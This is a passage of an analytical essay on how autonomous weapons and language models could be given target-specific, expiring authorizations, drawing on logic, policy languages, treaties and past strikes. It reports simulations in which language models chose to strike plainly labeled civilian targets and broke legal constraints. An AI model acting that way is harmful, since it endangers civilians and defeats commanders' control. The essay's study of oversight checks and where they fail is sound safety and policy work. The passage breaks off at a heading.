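*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how three language models chose targets in a simulated crisis. In each run, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country could choose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included diplomacy and strikes on military, civilian and dual-use targets (those that serve both purposes, such as power stations and railway stations). Drinkall ran each model 30 times, with the crisis set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

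| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average civilian strikes per run | Average dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The civilian targets included a refugee camp, a hospital and a religious gathering, all plainly labeled, so choosing any of them was a serious failure. Each model could choose up to 252 actions per run, so even LLaMA-3.1's civilian strikes made up under 2% of the maximum. The difference in the average number of civilian strikes was statistically significant only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5.

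The expected harm per civilian or dual-use strike also rose during the simulations, from 16.5 casualties in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Drinkall based each target type's casualty figure on three historical attacks and intends the figures only for comparing models. The three models are well behind current ones, so their error rates are a poor guide to what newer systems would do.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Two military law experts annotated each scenario. The legal dilemmas included human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings. Each model's score was the share of legal constraints that its recommendations respected. The leading proprietary models broadly complied with the law, while small models designed for limited hardware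 had violation rates approaching 70%.

The small models' results matter for robots because a machine that may lose contact with its base has to run its model on board, with limited computing power. Li and colleagues found that performance also dropped sharply when they compressed models to fit such hardware or withheld information from them. Asking models to reason explicitly before answering reduced violations.

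Neither test measures whether a model can recognize that a lawful attack has become unnecessary. Drinkall left strikes on military targets out of the analysis, so a model could bomb airbases needlessly without affecting its results. Li and colleagues built their legal scenarios around actions that made tactical sense but might be unlawful, whereas sinking the empty boat is lawful but may serve no tactical purpose.

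Researchers could test whether a model judges necessity by giving it pairs of scenarios that differ only in whether the attack still serves a purpose. In one, the boat is going back for more troops, and in the other, the robot has received a report that the enemy has called off the crossing. A model that sank the boat in both cases would be following the order without judging necessity, and one that spared it in both would be failing to defend the bridge. Experienced officers should answer the same pairs, because if they disagreed on many, researchers would have no clear standard for marking the model's answers.

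## How can an authorization for one target be written for a machine?

Until machines can judge necessity on the spot, officers have to judge it beforehand and write their judgment in a form a program can check. The orders at the bridge cover only types of target. Suppose a drone now reveals that the officers directing the river crossing are in one enemy carrier on the north road. The bridge commander, Major Reyes, wants the robot to attack that carrier and leave the others alone.

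The constraint record that Arkin's team published in 2009 has no field for a particular target, the officer who issued the constraint, or its start and end times. Reyes could type these details of the order into the full description, but the program does not evaluate that field.

The logical form does not help either, because it uses propositional logic, which treats each statement, such as "the target is a convoy", as a single unit. A rule built from such units applies to any convoy and cannot specify a particular one. An engineer could add the unit "the target is carrier 17", but the logic would not connect it with "carrier 17 has left the north road". Software outside the logic would also have to do the hard part, deciding whether the new statement was true.

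### A record for one carrier

Reyes's order needs more fields. In this invented example, the third column gives a case where the check correctly stops the attack, and the last column gives a case where it could lead the robot to the wrong decision.

| Field | Entry | The robot holds its fire if | The check can go wrong if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Carrier 17, a single vehicle | It has found a different carrier | Two units use the number 17 for different vehicles |
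| Identifying evidence | Tall antenna and pale replacement door; 95% certainty that this is carrier 17 | Its certainty is below 95% | The enemy fits a pale door to another carrier |
| Place | North road, from the quarry to the river | The carrier has entered the village | The robot's position is off by 200 meters |
| Purpose | Stop the officers on board from directing the crossing | No direct check | The officers have moved to another vehicle |
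| Issuer | Major Reyes, bridge commander | The digital signature is not hers | Someone has stolen her signing key |
| Validity period | 14:00 to 20:00 on May 3 | The time is 20:01 | The robot's clock is slow |
| Ending conditions | Carrier destroyed, abandoned or captured; crossing called off | It knows that one of these has happened | The news has not reached it |
| Source order | Operation order 12, paragraph 3 | Headquarters has withdrawn order 12 | It holds an old list of orders |

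If all seven checks pass, the record counts as one true obligation in Arkin's formula. The prohibitions still apply, so the robot may not fire if the crew surrenders.

The purpose has no separate check because a camera cannot show what the officers inside the carrier are doing. Reyes can turn part of the purpose into ending conditions, as she has done with the crossing. She could also require the robot to have detected the carrier's command radio within the past ten minutes. Without such a condition, the robot could destroy the carrier after the officers had left it, even though every check had passed.

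The program should reject any authorization record with a blank field. If it instead reads a missing end time as "no limit", a typing slip gives the robot an authorization that never expires.

More checks also mean more missed targets. If each of the seven checks wrongly fails 2% of the time, and the failures are independent, the robot will refuse about 13% of the attacks that Reyes wanted. That may be acceptable if the checks prevent attacks on the wrong carrier, but a commander who loses too many targets may go back to a broad order.

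### One object, a class or an area

Reyes could authorize attacks in three ways, where *x* is whatever the robot proposes to attack.

- Individual: *x* is carrier 17.
- Class: *x* is an enemy carrier.
- Area: *x* is an enemy military vehicle inside the river sector.

When Reyes authorizes an attack on carrier 17, she has evidence about that vehicle and a reason to want it destroyed. When she authorizes attacks on enemy carriers, she judges that any enemy carrier is worth attacking, including ones nobody has seen yet. An area authorization applies her judgment to several kinds of vehicle. It still has to specify what the robot may attack there, because otherwise it would permit an attack on a farmer's truck in the river sector. Arkin's convoy rule, which used kill zones, combined a class of target with an area.

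If the software mistakes a certain model of farm loader for a carrier, a robot with a class authorization may attack every such loader it meets. An individual authorization that ends with the first attack limits the robot to one such attack. Reyes could get some of the same protection by capping the number of attacks under a class authorization.

*Humanitarian Algorithms* (Musandu, 2014) proposes that a target's characteristics should act as keys that release the weapon. The robot could begin a lethal action only after fully verifying that the action complied with the laws of war, the rules of engagement, and the owner's ethics and worldview. This requires a positive match, and Musandu contrasts it with Arkin's governor, which only restrains attacks that other software has proposed. But a detailed description may still fit more than one object, and two carriers with the same characteristics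 would both release the weapon.

A description can also come to fit a different object. If Reyes authorizes an attack on "the carrier at the quarry", and carrier 17 then drives off and carrier 18 pulls in, the description now fits carrier 18. The record should fix the target as carrier 17 when she issues the authorization, and use the quarry only as evidence of where to look.

### Finding the same carrier again

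While carrier 17 stays in view, the robot can keep identifying it as the same vehicle. Suppose the carrier drives behind a wood and the robot loses it for six minutes. At 40 kilometers an hour, it could have gone 4 kilometers, and three other carriers of the same model are within that distance. When a carrier comes into view, the robot's software may classify it as an enemy carrier with 99% confidence, but that figure does not show whether it is carrier 17.

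Suppose that all four are equally likely at first, so the odds in favor of carrier 17 are 1 to 3. The robot's camera reports a pale door 90% of the time when it looks at carrier 17, and 2% of the time when it looks at one of the others. A report of a pale door therefore multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.02, or 45:

odds that this is carrier 17 = 1/3 × 45 = 15 to 1, or about 94%

The record requires 95%, so the robot must not fire. With ten carriers in range instead of four, the same report would give a certainty of only 83%. The certainty depends on how many similar vehicles are nearby, and the robot may not have that count. A second mark with the same error rates would raise the four-carrier figure above 99%, but only if the two marks were independent. They might not be, because a workshop that repaired several command vehicles could have given them all the same antenna and the same pale door.

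*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) gives an example in which someone knows that the killer is the owner of the knife, but does not know that Moe is the killer. Moe owns the knife. If a program handles knowledge like any other relation in first-order logic, it can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and falsely conclude that the person knows Moe is the killer. At the bridge, the robot may know that its target is the carrier that left the quarry at noon, and the vehicle in front of it may be that carrier, but it doesn't follow that the robot has identified the vehicle as its target. The paper's logic blocks the faulty step by using a separate operator for knowledge.

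An authorization can also fail if the target has two names. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord normally assume that each object has at most one name. If the drone's operators call the carrier "track 12" and the robot's software calls it "track 40", a program that makes this assumption would treat the carrier as two vehicles. The authorization for track 12 would not cover track 40, so the robot would fail to attack its authorized target.

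### Logics with names and times

First-order logic has names for individual objects and variables that stand for any object, so it can express both "attack carrier 17" and "attack every enemy carrier". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add duty and time. In their notation, O(*a*, *t*, σ, φ) means that agent *a*, at time *t* in situation σ, ought to make φ true. Under Reyes's order, the robot ought to attack carrier 17 at 15:00 while the crossing is under way. Their logic also includes the event calculus, a set of rules about how events start and end states of affairs. Issuing the order could start the state "carrier 17 is authorized", and destroying the carrier could end it.

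Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's system automates the doctrine of double effect, which under certain conditions permits an act whose harm is an unintended side effect. They tested it on two trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill two people. The program approved switching the trolley to a track where it would kill one person, and rejected pushing a person in front of it. Each simulation took about a second or less. The researchers supplied the duty to save the two people by hand. The program also could not handle uncertain facts, so it could not use a figure like the 94% above.

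The system does not demand positive authorization. Its first condition is only that the act is not forbidden, which is weak permission. (The printed formula has a stray negation and, read literally, would reject an act that the program had proved was not forbidden.) A designer could write either of these tests in the same notation:

- Prohibition-only: the program cannot prove O(robot, now, σ, the robot does not attack carrier 17).
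- Licensing condition: the program can prove O(robot, now, σ, the robot attacks carrier 17).

The choice between the prohibition-only test and the licensing condition matters most when the program fails to reach an answer. No procedure can settle every question in first-order logic, so a search for a proof may never finish, and an engineer has to set a time limit. If time runs out, the robot may fire under the prohibition-only test because the program has not proved a ban, but it holds its fire under the licensing condition because the program has not proved a duty.

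*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) applies the same logic to a machine that supervises people. In one of its two simulations, the AI blocks a person's action because it proves that the action is impermissible and cannot prove that an exception applies. In the other, it allows a person's action. The AI requires a positive justification only after it has proved that the act is impermissible. If a designer made every lethal act impermissible by default, the proof of an exception would work like a licensing condition.

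Other logics treat time in more detail, though some of their features are poorly suited to weapons. *Governing Governance* (2017) surveys logics in which an agent has a duty to do something before a deadline, and the duty typically lasts until the agent fulfills it, even after the deadline. That suits a debt, but if the robot has not found carrier 17 by 20:00, the duty could still permit an attack at 21:00. The programmer would have to specify that the duty ends at the deadline.

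*Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) treats duties as arising from earlier actions. Its worked example concerns whether a door ought to be locked after someone unlocks it at time 10 and presses a button at time 20. A program could similarly derive a robot's duty from an order Reyes gave at 14:00, which would make each obligation traceable to a recorded event.

*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) includes a definition under which an agent brings about a result only if its choice guarantees the result and the result was not already inevitable. If carrier 17 is about to roll into a ravine whatever the robot does, the robot cannot bring about the carrier's destruction in this sense. The definition comes close to a test of whether an attack is needed. But the framework derives duties from the values that somebody assigns to many possible futures, so the robot could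 acquire a duty to attack without an officer's order.

### Policy languages

Companies face a more ordinary version of this problem when software decides who may open a file. Policy languages such as XACML, Open Policy Agent and Cedar express the rules, and a separate program checks each request against them. In Cedar, the program allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. This is Arkin's formula with permissions in place of obligations. A Cedar rule can also name one user and one file, as Reyes needs to name one robot and one carrier.

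Another language, ODRL, covers permissions, prohibitions and duties in the use of digital material. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) compare these languages and point out that they evaluate the rules currently in force, whereas a legal record needs two dates. One shows when a rule applied to an act, and the other shows which version of the rule was in force when the program evaluated it. Suppose Reyes shortens the permitted stretch of road at 15:10, but the robot fires at 15:20 using the old version. To understand the attack, investigators need to know which rule applied at 15:20 and which one the robot checked.

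Duties are harder to express than permissions. *Event Systems and Access Control* attaches duties to events. For example, a borrower must make a payment while a loan is outstanding. Under the paper's strict interpretation, which leaves out real-time deadlines, the system fulfills the duty if the payment eventually occurs. A robot with a duty of this kind to sink an enemy boat would therefore fulfill it even if it sank the boat a week after the crossing.

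Similar tools now exist for AI agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes languages in which testers specify which classes of action need prior authorization. A checker then blocks violations at the point where the model's output would become a command to another system, which would be a natural place for a licensing condition. The paper also describes contracts that an agent satisfies by complying with at least a stated probability. These may suit a model's general behavior, but they would be a poor substitute for the authorization check, because a robot held to a 99% standard could make one unauthorized attack in every hundred and still comply.

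### The Naval Postgraduate School's mission ontology

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California started from the orders that officers give to human crews. In *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2017) created a Mission Execution Ontology, a formal vocabulary for describing missions and checking that they make sense. A mission consists of linked goals, such as searching an area. A goal can succeed, fail, or end because the vehicle detects that continuing would break a constraint, and each outcome can lead to a different next goal.

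Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) explain in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* how the software validates a mission. Planners list which goals each vehicle can complete and which constraints it can tell it is about to break. The software can then prove that the vehicles can do their tasks and that no path through the mission leads a vehicle to break a constraint. These proofs assume that the sensors work. If planners have listed a vehicle as able to recognize a surrender, the mission passes validation even if the vehicle later fails to notice a white flag.

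The team tried its earlier ideas about robot control on two underwater vehicles at sea. It has since drawn up four naval missions for the ontology and shown them in simulation. One is to recover a sailor who has fallen overboard, and another is to deter pirates, escalating to lethal force if necessary.

The Mission Execution Ontology can express positive authorization but doesn't require it. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, in *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, list time limits and permission prerequisites among the constraints that planners can add to orders. A constraint can also require the vehicle to consult a commander before it uses lethal force. If a planner leaves that constraint out, the mission can still pass the software's checks.

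A subtler problem is that OWL, the language of the ontology, assumes that a database may be incomplete. Suppose the planners add a rule that every lethal goal has an authorization, and someone enters an attack on carrier 17 but forgets to enter the authorization. The software would infer that an unlisted authorization exists instead of reporting an error, which is close to the worst mistake a program could make with a licensing condition. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that restrictions meant to limit what exists can instead lead the software to infer new entities.

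OWL also allows one object to have several names, so the software sometimes infers unexpectedly that two entries refer to the same thing. If a rule gives each authorization exactly one target, and a clerk enters both track 12 and track 40, the software can infer that they are the same vehicle. The authorization would then cover a carrier that Reyes never chose. The team is exploring SHACL, a language for checking whether data has the required form, which could flag both mistakes.

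### Orders as executable clauses

Blycha and colleagues propose turning ROE, the commander's intent and the mission plan into clauses that a program applies before a system acts. A planner writes the plan in the usual operation order format and pairs some paragraphs with fixed rules. Each rule gives a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. Those paragraphs keep their ordinary meaning, and the code covers only what the planner can express as a rule. In Reyes's record, the purpose could stay in words while the times and places went into code.

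A component called the legal interlock checks each act and then allows it, denies it, escalates it to a responsible person, or forwards it to another part of the system for a decision. A machine-learning component can make the result stricter but cannot turn a denial into approval. Clauses set the area, period and target classes of a mission, and the interlock denies or escalates any engagement outside them. For some engagements, planners can require separate approval from a commander and a legal officer.

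This design does require positive authorization, because an attack has to fall within the approved plan. The published clauses concern classes of target, but a planner could presumably write a clause for carrier 17 if other software could establish that the robot had found that carrier. Blycha and colleagues leave the judgments of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer.

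The worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, with four clauses on board and two at its base. Blycha and colleagues reserve lethal weapons for a later paper, and they are still awaiting results from simulations of the wider system, but they cite evidence from civilian software for keeping rules outside the model. In one study of ten models, a small model inside a fixed layer of checks judged which requests to refuse more accurately than any of the frontier models without that layer. The models were giving public-sector advice, so the study supports the general approach but provides no evidence about targeting.

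### Rules given to a language model

In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) give the rules to a language model instead. Their system stores 30 rules for a military checkpoint. For each command, it retrieves the three rules closest to the command in wording and passes them to the model with the robots' positions and status. The model writes a plan, and then the same model, with different instructions, judges whether the plan complies.

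Solanki and colleagues tested four small models on ten commands in a simulated checkpoint. Gemma-2B succeeded on all ten, taking about 4 seconds on average. Qwen-2.5-7B failed every command that involved an unknown vehicle, several events at once or a conflict with policy. None of the ten commands ordered an attack, so the results do not show whether any of the models would have refused to carry out an unauthorized attack.

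The rules are mostly limits and procedures. One prohibits lethal force unless sensors confirm hostile intent, and another requires defensive monitoring when intent is unclear. Neither requires an officer to authorize the target first. A robot that confirmed hostile intent and satisfied the other rules could therefore use force without an authorization like the one for carrier 17.

Because the system retrieves only three rules, it could also fail to give the model the rule on lethal force when a command calls for it. One of the system's two measures of similarity divides the number of words that a command and a rule share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The command "Engage the vehicle at the west gate" shares no words with the rule on lethal force, which therefore scores 0. It shares "at" and "gate" with a rule about keeping a robot at each gate, which scores 2/15, or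 about 0.13. The other measure, which compares the wording more loosely, might correct the ranking.

A model given the right rule might still not apply it. Even the best model Li and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6, respected only 92% of the legal constraints. Models that identified more of the constraints in a scenario also complied with more of them. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on the law of war, ROE and US military ethics rules, also found critical gaps.

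If the retrieval program misses a prohibition, the result is as dangerous as if nobody had loaded it. An engineer could still use a language model to plan the robot's missions and have fixed code check every prohibition and the full authorization record before each shot.

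## When should an authorization expire, and how is it kept current?

Major Reyes authorized an attack on carrier 17 from 14:00 to 20:00. By 16:00 the crew may have surrendered, or army medics may have turned the carrier into an ambulance, and an attack would then be unlawful. If instead the officers directing the river crossing have moved to another vehicle, no prohibition protects the carrier, so the robot will hold its fire only if the authorization has ended.

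### Rules that depend on the moment of attack

Several rules in Additional Protocol I turn on the facts at the time of an attack, including the article 52(2) test of military advantage. Civilians, under article 51(3), lose their protection only "for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's 2009 guidance treats a civilian who drives ammunition to an active firing position as taking part, and counts the journeys there and back. Once he is home, soldiers may not attack him. An officer who authorized an attack on him at noon would have to end it at a time she could only guess. (On the ICRC's view, someone with a lasting combat role in an armed group remains a lawful target for as long as he keeps that role, so an authorization to attack him could reasonably last longer.)

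Article 41 protects anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly shows an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness. The protection starts at once, regardless of any order, and ends if the person commits a hostile act or tries to escape. No officer could set these times in advance, so the robot has to check continuously for surrender and injury, as Arkin's governor does.

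Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack already ordered or begun if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC considers these rules to be customary law, which binds every state.

The phrase "becomes apparent" is hard to apply when the person who learns of a change cannot reach the weapon. If a drone operator tells Reyes at 16:00 that carrier 17 is now an ambulance, but the robot is out of radio range, the change is apparent to her and she cannot cancel the attack. The article does not specify what she should have arranged beforehand. A lawyer could argue that other parts of article 57, which require planners to take all feasible precautions, already prohibit a six-hour authorization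 for a weapon that nobody can recall when the target is likely to change. That argument would be much stronger for an attack on the ammunition driver than for an attack on a tank.

None of these rules requires Reyes to call off an attack if the officers have left carrier 17, because destroying an enemy vehicle still offers some advantage. If she wants the authorization to end when its purpose no longer applies, she has to arrange that herself.

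### Mines that have to become harmless

The law already requires some weapons to expire. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 bans unanchored contact mines at sea unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes once they have missed. Because the hour begins when control ends rather than when the mine is laid, the rule for unanchored mines is a close precedent for a radio authorization that lapses when contact stops. Such a requirement can take effect slowly. States that did not yet have compliant mines promised only to convert their old ones as soon as possible.

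The landmine rules are more exact. Amended Protocol II (1996) belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states are now discussing autonomous weapons. When aircraft or artillery scatter anti-personnel mines, the protocol requires at least 90% of the activated mines to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it when an essential part, such as the battery, runs out. Together, the two mechanisms must leave no more than 1 in 1,000 activated mines working after 120 days.

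Out of 1,000 mines, up to 100 may survive the first deadline, and the backup may fail in only 1 of those 100. If the two mechanisms fail independently, each can be much less reliable than the pair. An engineer could do the same for the bridge robot by adding a separate hardware timer that disconnects the firing circuit. A software fault that froze the robot's main clock at 15:00 would then not leave its weapons available all night.

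The protocol's rule for other scattered mines, such as those meant for vehicles, is closer to Reyes's problem. As far as feasible, these mines must stop functioning once they no longer serve the military purpose they were laid for. A mine cannot detect when that happens, so in practice someone has to estimate a number of days and build that limit into the mine.

These rules limit how long a mine stays dangerous but do little to control whom it kills during that time. Most states went further and gave up all anti-personnel mines, including self-destructing ones, under the Ottawa Convention of 1997. Likewise, an end time on a robot's authorization cannot make up for poor target identification before it expires.

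### Four ways to end an authorization

Reyes has four mechanisms available, which behave very differently when the radio link fails.

| Mechanism | Example for carrier 17 | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed end time | The authorization ends at 20:00 | It still ends on time |
| Ending event | It ends when the carrier is destroyed or the crossing is called off | It ends only if the robot can detect the event itself |
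| Renewal | It lapses 30 minutes after Reyes last renewed it | It lapses, even if the order is still good |
| Revocation | Reyes sends a message canceling it | It continues, because the message does not arrive |

A fixed end time is the simplest of these, but it depends on an accurate clock. Many machines take the time from satellite navigation signals, which an enemy can jam or fake, and internal clocks drift. If the authorization ends at 20:00 and the robot's clock could be wrong by two minutes, the robot should stop firing at 19:58. The designer also has to decide whether the authorization must be valid when the robot fires or when the weapon hits. If it must be valid when the weapon hits, and a missile needs 30 seconds to reach the carrier, the robot should fire no later than 19:57:30.

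Ending an authorization when specified events occur fits the purpose of an attack more closely than a time limit does. The robot can detect some of these events itself, such as carrier 17 burning, but it must learn of others by radio, such as the enemy calling off the crossing or the two governments agreeing to a ceasefire. An authorization that ends only on events reported by radio could remain in force after the war if the robot lost contact.

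With renewal, the robot loses its authority unless it keeps receiving renewals from Reyes. Each period should start when she signs the renewal, not when the robot receives it. Otherwise, an hour's delay in a faulty relay would make an hour-old decision count as new. Numbering the renewals would let the robot discard duplicates.

A person also has to consider each renewal. If a computer at the command post sends renewals automatically, they show only that the radio works. Reyes could instead be required to confirm every 30 minutes that she still believes the officers are in carrier 17. This is easy with one authorization. With 20 robots, each holding one authorization, she would have to answer a request every 90 seconds on average, and she would probably start approving them without checking.

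Revocation lets her act on news immediately, but it is the only one of the four mechanisms that relies entirely on a message getting through. If the robot does not acknowledge the message, she cannot tell whether the link lost her order or the robot's reply. If she also stops renewing the authorization, it ends within 30 minutes even if the robot receives nothing.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes the V2U, a Russian munition in use that operates without a radio link. Nobody can renew or revoke such a weapon's authorization after launch, so it can expire only at a fixed time or when the weapon itself senses a specified event.

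Frequent renewal also conflicts with mission command, the approach many armies prefer, in which a leader states the purpose of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to extend this approach to robots. They think the usual demand for "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and amounts to micromanagement. They quote Australian doctrine, in which the commander's intent guides subordinates "in lieu of further mission orders". They also list narrow bandwidth, delays and unstable signals among the conditions military robots face. These conditions make constant renewal hard.

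A good lieutenant who loses contact with his commander can work out from the commander's intent that an order has become pointless. If he sees the officers get out of carrier 17, he will go after them instead of the carrier. Mission command therefore supports long authorizations only for robots that can apply a commander's intent in this way. Even Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" when they ask whether machines can meet several of mission command's principles.

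### How long should it last?

Suppose Reyes has to renew the robot's authorization periodically, over a link that sometimes fails. A short renewal period will often leave the robot unable to attack carrier 17 when she still wants it to, but a long one gives the robot more time to act on an order she would have withdrawn.

To gauge the size of the trade-off, suppose outages last 30 minutes on average and an order like this one stays valid for 10 hours on average. Both end at random, with no moment more likely than another. While the link works, Reyes's post constantly renews the authorization, so the robot starts each outage with a full period left. Over 1,000 outages, the robot is out of contact for about 500 hours.

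| Length of authorization | Hours in which the robot may not attack, though the order is still good | Hours in which it may attack on a stale order | Longest possible time on a stale order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 336 | 1 | 10 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 167 | 6.5 | 30 minutes |
| 1 hour | 58 | 14 | 1 hour |
| 2 hours | 7 | 22 | 2 hours |
| 6 hours | 0 | 24 | 6 hours |

Extending the expiry time from 10 minutes to 30 gives the robot 169 more useful hours and about 5 more hours on an out-of-date order, a ratio of 31 to 1. Extending it from one hour to two adds 51 useful hours and about 7 out-of-date ones, a ratio of 7 to 1. The ratio falls because an order is more likely to be out of date the longer the robot has gone without news.

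The best length follows from that probability. If orders go stale at a rate λ (here 0.1 per hour), the chance that one is still good after time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). As in the month at the bridge, let *V* be the value of an attack that Reyes would want and *H* the harm of one that she would not. The authorization should keep running while e^(−λ*t*) × *V* is greater than (1 − e^(−λ*t*)) × *H*. The two sides are equal when

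*t* = (1/λ) × ln(1 + *V*/*H*)

The authorization should last about 2 hours and 53 minutes if an unwanted attack is 3 times as bad as a wanted one is good, 29 minutes if it is 20 times as bad, and 6 minutes if it is 100 times as bad.

The formula does not include the average length of an outage. An unreliable radio makes the robot lose useful hours more often, which may tempt officers to issue longer authorizations, but old information is no more accurate when the radio is unreliable.

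The weakest assumption is that outages happen at random. An enemy who knows about the 30-minute limit can jam the link for 31 minutes and then start the crossing, and the robot will be disarmed when Reyes needs it most. If jamming made an attack on carrier 17 three times as valuable as usual, the calculated limit would rise from 29 minutes to 84. It might be better to give each authorization its own time limit. The one for carrier 17 rests on a guess about who is inside, so it should expire soon after contact is lost. The order to destroy enemy boats in the river could last until morning, because an enemy boat that approaches the bridge during heavy jamming is probably part of a crossing.

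### Strikes on old or missing information

Three well-documented attacks on protected buildings show how targeting data can fail. An order that had stayed in force too long was not the main problem in any of them.

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the agency had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms procurement office nearby but had used a faulty method to locate it. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. One intelligence officer raised doubts about the location, but the strike went ahead. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

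On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew was looking for a building that the Taliban had reportedly seized. MSF had given US forces the hospital's coordinates days earlier, and the hospital was on the list of places not to attack. But according to the US military's investigation, the crew took off early without that list, and an equipment failure then kept it from receiving updates in flight. General John Campbell, the American commander, later said that the attack began at 2:08 a.m. and that MSF reached an American officer by phone at 2:20. The officer's headquarters did not recognize the mistake until 2:37, when the gunship had already stopped firing.

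The time it takes to revoke an authorization includes the time people need to understand what they have heard, which was 17 minutes at Kunduz. An authorization that expired every 10 minutes would have forced a pause during the attack, though the officers might have renewed it if they still believed they had the right building.

The most recent case is the strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In March, the *New York Times* reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that officers had prepared the target from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The school building had once been part of the naval base next to it, which American forces were attacking.

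The orders at Belgrade and Minab were recent but relied on old information, so an end time on the orders would not have helped. A separate date on each piece of evidence could have helped, along with a rule that no authorization may outlast the evidence it depends on. Suppose the drone last recorded carrier 17's antenna and pale door at 13:40, and Reyes allows such sightings to count for two hours. The authorization would end at 15:40 unless somebody saw the carrier again, even though her order runs until 20:00. For a building, planners might require a new image and a check of how people use the building, both from the past few days.

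Authorizations should expire when the information behind them is out of date, but applying the same rule to prohibitions would be dangerous. An entry on a list of protected places should never lapse just because nobody has confirmed it recently, since the building would then lose its protection through neglect. When the embassy moved, the safe course was to add the new address at once and remove the old one only after someone had checked it.

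### The Pentagon's directive

American policy contains a weak form of both expiry and renewal. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a system will complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. A system that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

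The limit on area is fairly recent. Scharre (2023) points out that the original 2012 directive limited only time. The new version also allows for other constraints on the environment and the operation. But its wording is weaker in another respect, because the old text told the department to "ensure" these things.

The directive sets no maximum number of hours. If Reyes intends to keep carrier 17 under authorization for six hours, a robot that keeps it under authorization for that long complies. The clause also takes effect only when a system fails to finish within the intended time or area, so it would not require a new decision at 16:00 even if the officers had changed vehicles.

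A different part of the policy may cover her robot anyway. Tan explains that the directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A robot that may attack only carrier 17 arguably belongs there, even if it spends hours searching alone. Under a rule in the 2012 version, weapons of this kind on unmanned vehicles that lost contact could not choose new targets, but the rule did not stop them from attacking targets an operator had already selected. Such a rule keeps a robot from widening its mission during an outage but does not keep it from acting on an out-of-date selection.

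On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. Before the order, the directive had never had a fixed schedule for revision (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*) and had last been updated in January 2023 (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the human judgment of commanders and operators (Gallego (2026)). A revision could fairly easily tighten the clause on time and area, for example by requiring a stated end time for every authorization and a new decision after any loss of contact.

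### The Red Cross and targets that change

The ICRC approaches the problem mainly by limiting what can be targeted. In 2021 it called for limits on how long, where and on what scale forces use autonomous weapons, and for supervision that lets people intervene and deactivate them in time. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), it also asks states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, which are military however they are being used.

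Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then goes back to carrying only civilians before the strike. The bus was a military objective only because of its use. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object in the hours between an order and an attack, so the bus has a far higher λ in the formula above. If such a bus stays in military use for an hour on average, and a wrongful attack is 20 times as bad as a wanted one is good, an authorization should last about three minutes, which would come close to banning most robots out of contact from attacking it.

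The restriction would also fit much existing practice. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) observes that forces already use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under supervision, though the ICRC sees those constraints loosening. But the restriction would not help with carrier 17, which stays a military objective by nature after the officers have left it. It also would not protect a tank crew that surrenders, a problem the ICRC gives as one reason to ban weapons that target people directly.

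### The UN talks through November 2026

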